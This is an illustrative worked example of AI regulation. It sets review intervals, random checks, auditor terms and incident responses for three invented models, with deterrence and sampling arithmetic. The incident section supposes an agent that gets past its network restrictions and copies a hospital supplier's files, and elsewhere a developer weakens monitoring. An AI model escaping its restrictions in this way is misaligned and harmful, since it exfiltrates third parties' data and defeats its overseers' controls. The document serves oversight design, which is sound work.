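### A schedule for three models

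An invented developer has two deployed models, A and B, and is training a third, C. Model A is an older chat model that has recovered its cost. Model B cost $1 billion, came out on 1 January 2028 and earns $150 million a month, of which $60 million comes from agents that carry out tasks for customers. The developer expects C to replace B as its main product in January 2029. All the figures are illustrative.

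| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | 3 years, to 31 December 2030 | Long enough to recover the earlier $2 billion data centre |
| Permission for A | 12 months from 1 April 2028 | Little left to hold up, and few changes |
| Permission for B | 9 months, to 30 September 2028 | B recovers its cost in under 7 months |
| Permission for C | None until a pre-release check | A later review cannot undo some kinds of harm |
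| Scheduled reviews | A every 6 months, B every 3, governance and security yearly | B changes faster and can do more harm |
| Random checks | 4 a year on average, with a day's notice | The developer could switch monitoring back on before a known date |
| Auditor's term | 4 years, to 30 September 2031 | Time to learn the systems, with no renewal to win |

With a twelve-month permission, B would not need renewal before C replaces it, but the regulator would have to wait longer to act on a danger that is not among the grounds for suspension. A nine-month permission brings in $1.35 billion. The renewal then lasts another nine months so that B can substitute for C if C runs into trouble. To limit hold-up, the regulator fixes the grounds for refusing C before training starts.

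If a review of B costs $2 million and B has four hidden changes a year, each causing harm at a rate of $16 million a year, the interval formula gives three months. B also has twelve visible changes a year, each of which triggers a narrow review. If a review of A costs $1 million and A has two hidden changes a year, each causing harm at a rate of $4 million a year, the interval is six months.

The regulator's own staff carry out the random checks. The sanction is a one-month suspension of B, which would cost the developer $150 million, but the regulator might impose it in only one proven case out of ten. Suppose the developer could save $2 million a month by weakening its monitoring, and a check has a 50 per cent chance of detecting this. The expected penalty per check is then $7.5 million, so the deterrence condition requires a check at least every 3.75 months, and four checks a year are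 enough.

Each of the following triggers a review: a serious incident, the theft of model weights, a fourfold increase in effective compute, wider permissions for agents, a new safety policy, or reaching a preset score on a capability test that the auditor runs. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident and can send a partial report.

A common fund appoints and pays the auditor, a team of six that finished its three-month trial in December 2027. The developer can end the auditor's access only for causes listed in the contract. The auditor's term ends nine months after the licence does, so the two renewal decisions do not coincide.

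| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Developer licence begins; application to renew A is due |
| 29 February | Auditor reports on A and B |
| 24 March | Regulator decides on A |
| 30 April | Auditor reports on governance and security |
| 31 May | Auditor reports on B |
| June | Auditor checks C before it does any work inside the company |
| 2 July | Application to renew B is due |
| 31 August | Auditor reports on A and B |
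| 23 September | Regulator decides on B |
| October and November | Auditor checks C before release; a second evaluator reviews B |
| 15 December | Regulator decides on C, for release from 1 January 2029 |

The regulator also has to make sure the auditor can do all this work. Suppose a review of B takes 6 person-months, a review of A takes 3, the governance review takes 4, the two checks of C take 4 and 12, and each narrow review takes 1. The year's work comes to 62 person-months, and a team of six has 72 available. But the pre-release check of C takes up the whole team in October and November, so the fund pays a second evaluator to review B then.

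### Recomputing after a serious incident

On 10 May 2028, an agent running on B gets past its network restrictions and copies files from a hospital supplier. The developer reports this two days later, before it knows the full extent of the breach. The regulator suspends B's agents the same day but leaves its chat service running, so most customers notice nothing.

The investigation finds that five of the twelve changes that should trigger narrow reviews each year have been going unreported. That raises the number of hidden changes from four to nine, and the formula now gives two months between reviews of B. The investigation also finds gaps in the logs, which mean that a random check has only a 25 per cent chance of detecting weakened monitoring, down from 50 per cent. The regulator must now check at least every eight weeks or so, so it doubles the number of random checks to eight a year.

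| Choice | Before 10 May | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer licence and permission for A | To the end of 2030 and to March 2029 | No change |
| B's chat service | Permission to 30 September | No change |
| B's agents | Permission to 30 September | Suspended until a fix passes tests, then a limited return |
| Scheduled review of B | Every 3 months | Every 2 months, after the incident report on 30 June |
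| Random checks | 4 a year | 8 a year |
| C's first internal use | After a check in June | After a check in July, if C does not share the fault |
| Auditor's term | To September 2031 | No change |

The regulator does not end B's permission early, because that would punish the developer for reporting. The two-month suspension of the agents costs $120 million. If the developer had hidden the incident and been discovered, the regulator would have suspended the whole of B for two months, which would have cost $300 million. With a 56 per cent chance of discovery, concealment would have cost $168 million on average, so reporting was cheaper. If the developer had lied, the regulator would also have reviewed the three-year licence.

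Once the fix passes its tests, the agents return for a limited group of customers. The developer monitors every task, and the auditor separately checks a random half without revealing which ones. This is better than the FAA's alternate weeks because the developer cannot treat the checked tasks differently. If the auditor finds many problems that the developer missed, the monitoring still doesn't work.

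A few weeks without an escape would be weak evidence that escapes are very rare. If there are no escapes in $n$ independent tasks, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. To show that fewer than one task in 100,000 leads to an escape, the regulator would need about 300,000 tasks with no escapes, and monitoring that would have detected any that occurred.

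At the September renewal, the developer has to prove that the agents are safe, while the regulator needs a specific reason to refuse the chat service. The regulator can renew the chat service alone if the evidence on the agents is still weak. If the reviews in August, October and December are clean and the developer has closed the gaps in its logs, scheduled reviews go back to once every three months.

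The changes also raise the total work to 74 person-months, two more than the team has. The incident investigation takes 12 person-months instead of the 6 for the routine May review, and the shorter interval adds another review before the end of the year. The investigation occupies the team until the end of June, so the check of C moves to July and the second evaluator takes over A's August review. If the fund could not find a second evaluator with available staff, the regulator would have to delay C.

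### Signs that the schedule is failing

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals never change anything | Reviews find little, or the regulator ignores them | Have another evaluator repeat a sample |
| Repeated emergency extensions | Too few reviewers, or applications arrive too late | Stagger the dates and add staff |
| The next review starts before the last one is finished | The interval is shorter than a competent check | Narrow the review or delay releases |
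| Conditions have nothing to do with safety | Officials are using renewals for hold-up | Let a court or panel strike them out |
| The regulator sets criteria after it has decided | It cannot show that the developer improved | Publish measures at the start of each period |
| A refused model stays in use for a year | Appeals are too slow, or users have no substitute | Set hearing dates and test the substitute |
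| Outsiders discover most incidents | The developer conceals problems or does not look for them | Search the logs independently |

One uneventful renewal means very little. If one renewal in ten ought to produce a new condition or a refusal, there is a 12 per cent chance that 20 in a row produce neither, and a 4 per cent chance that 30 do. Five developers with three model decisions a year each would reach 30 renewals in two years. A regulator shouldn't invent conditions to appear active, so it should publish what each review found as well as what it changed.

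Someone outside the regulator needs to look for these signs, as the inspector general did at the FAA, because officials who extend a permission rather than admit to a backlog are unlikely to report themselves.
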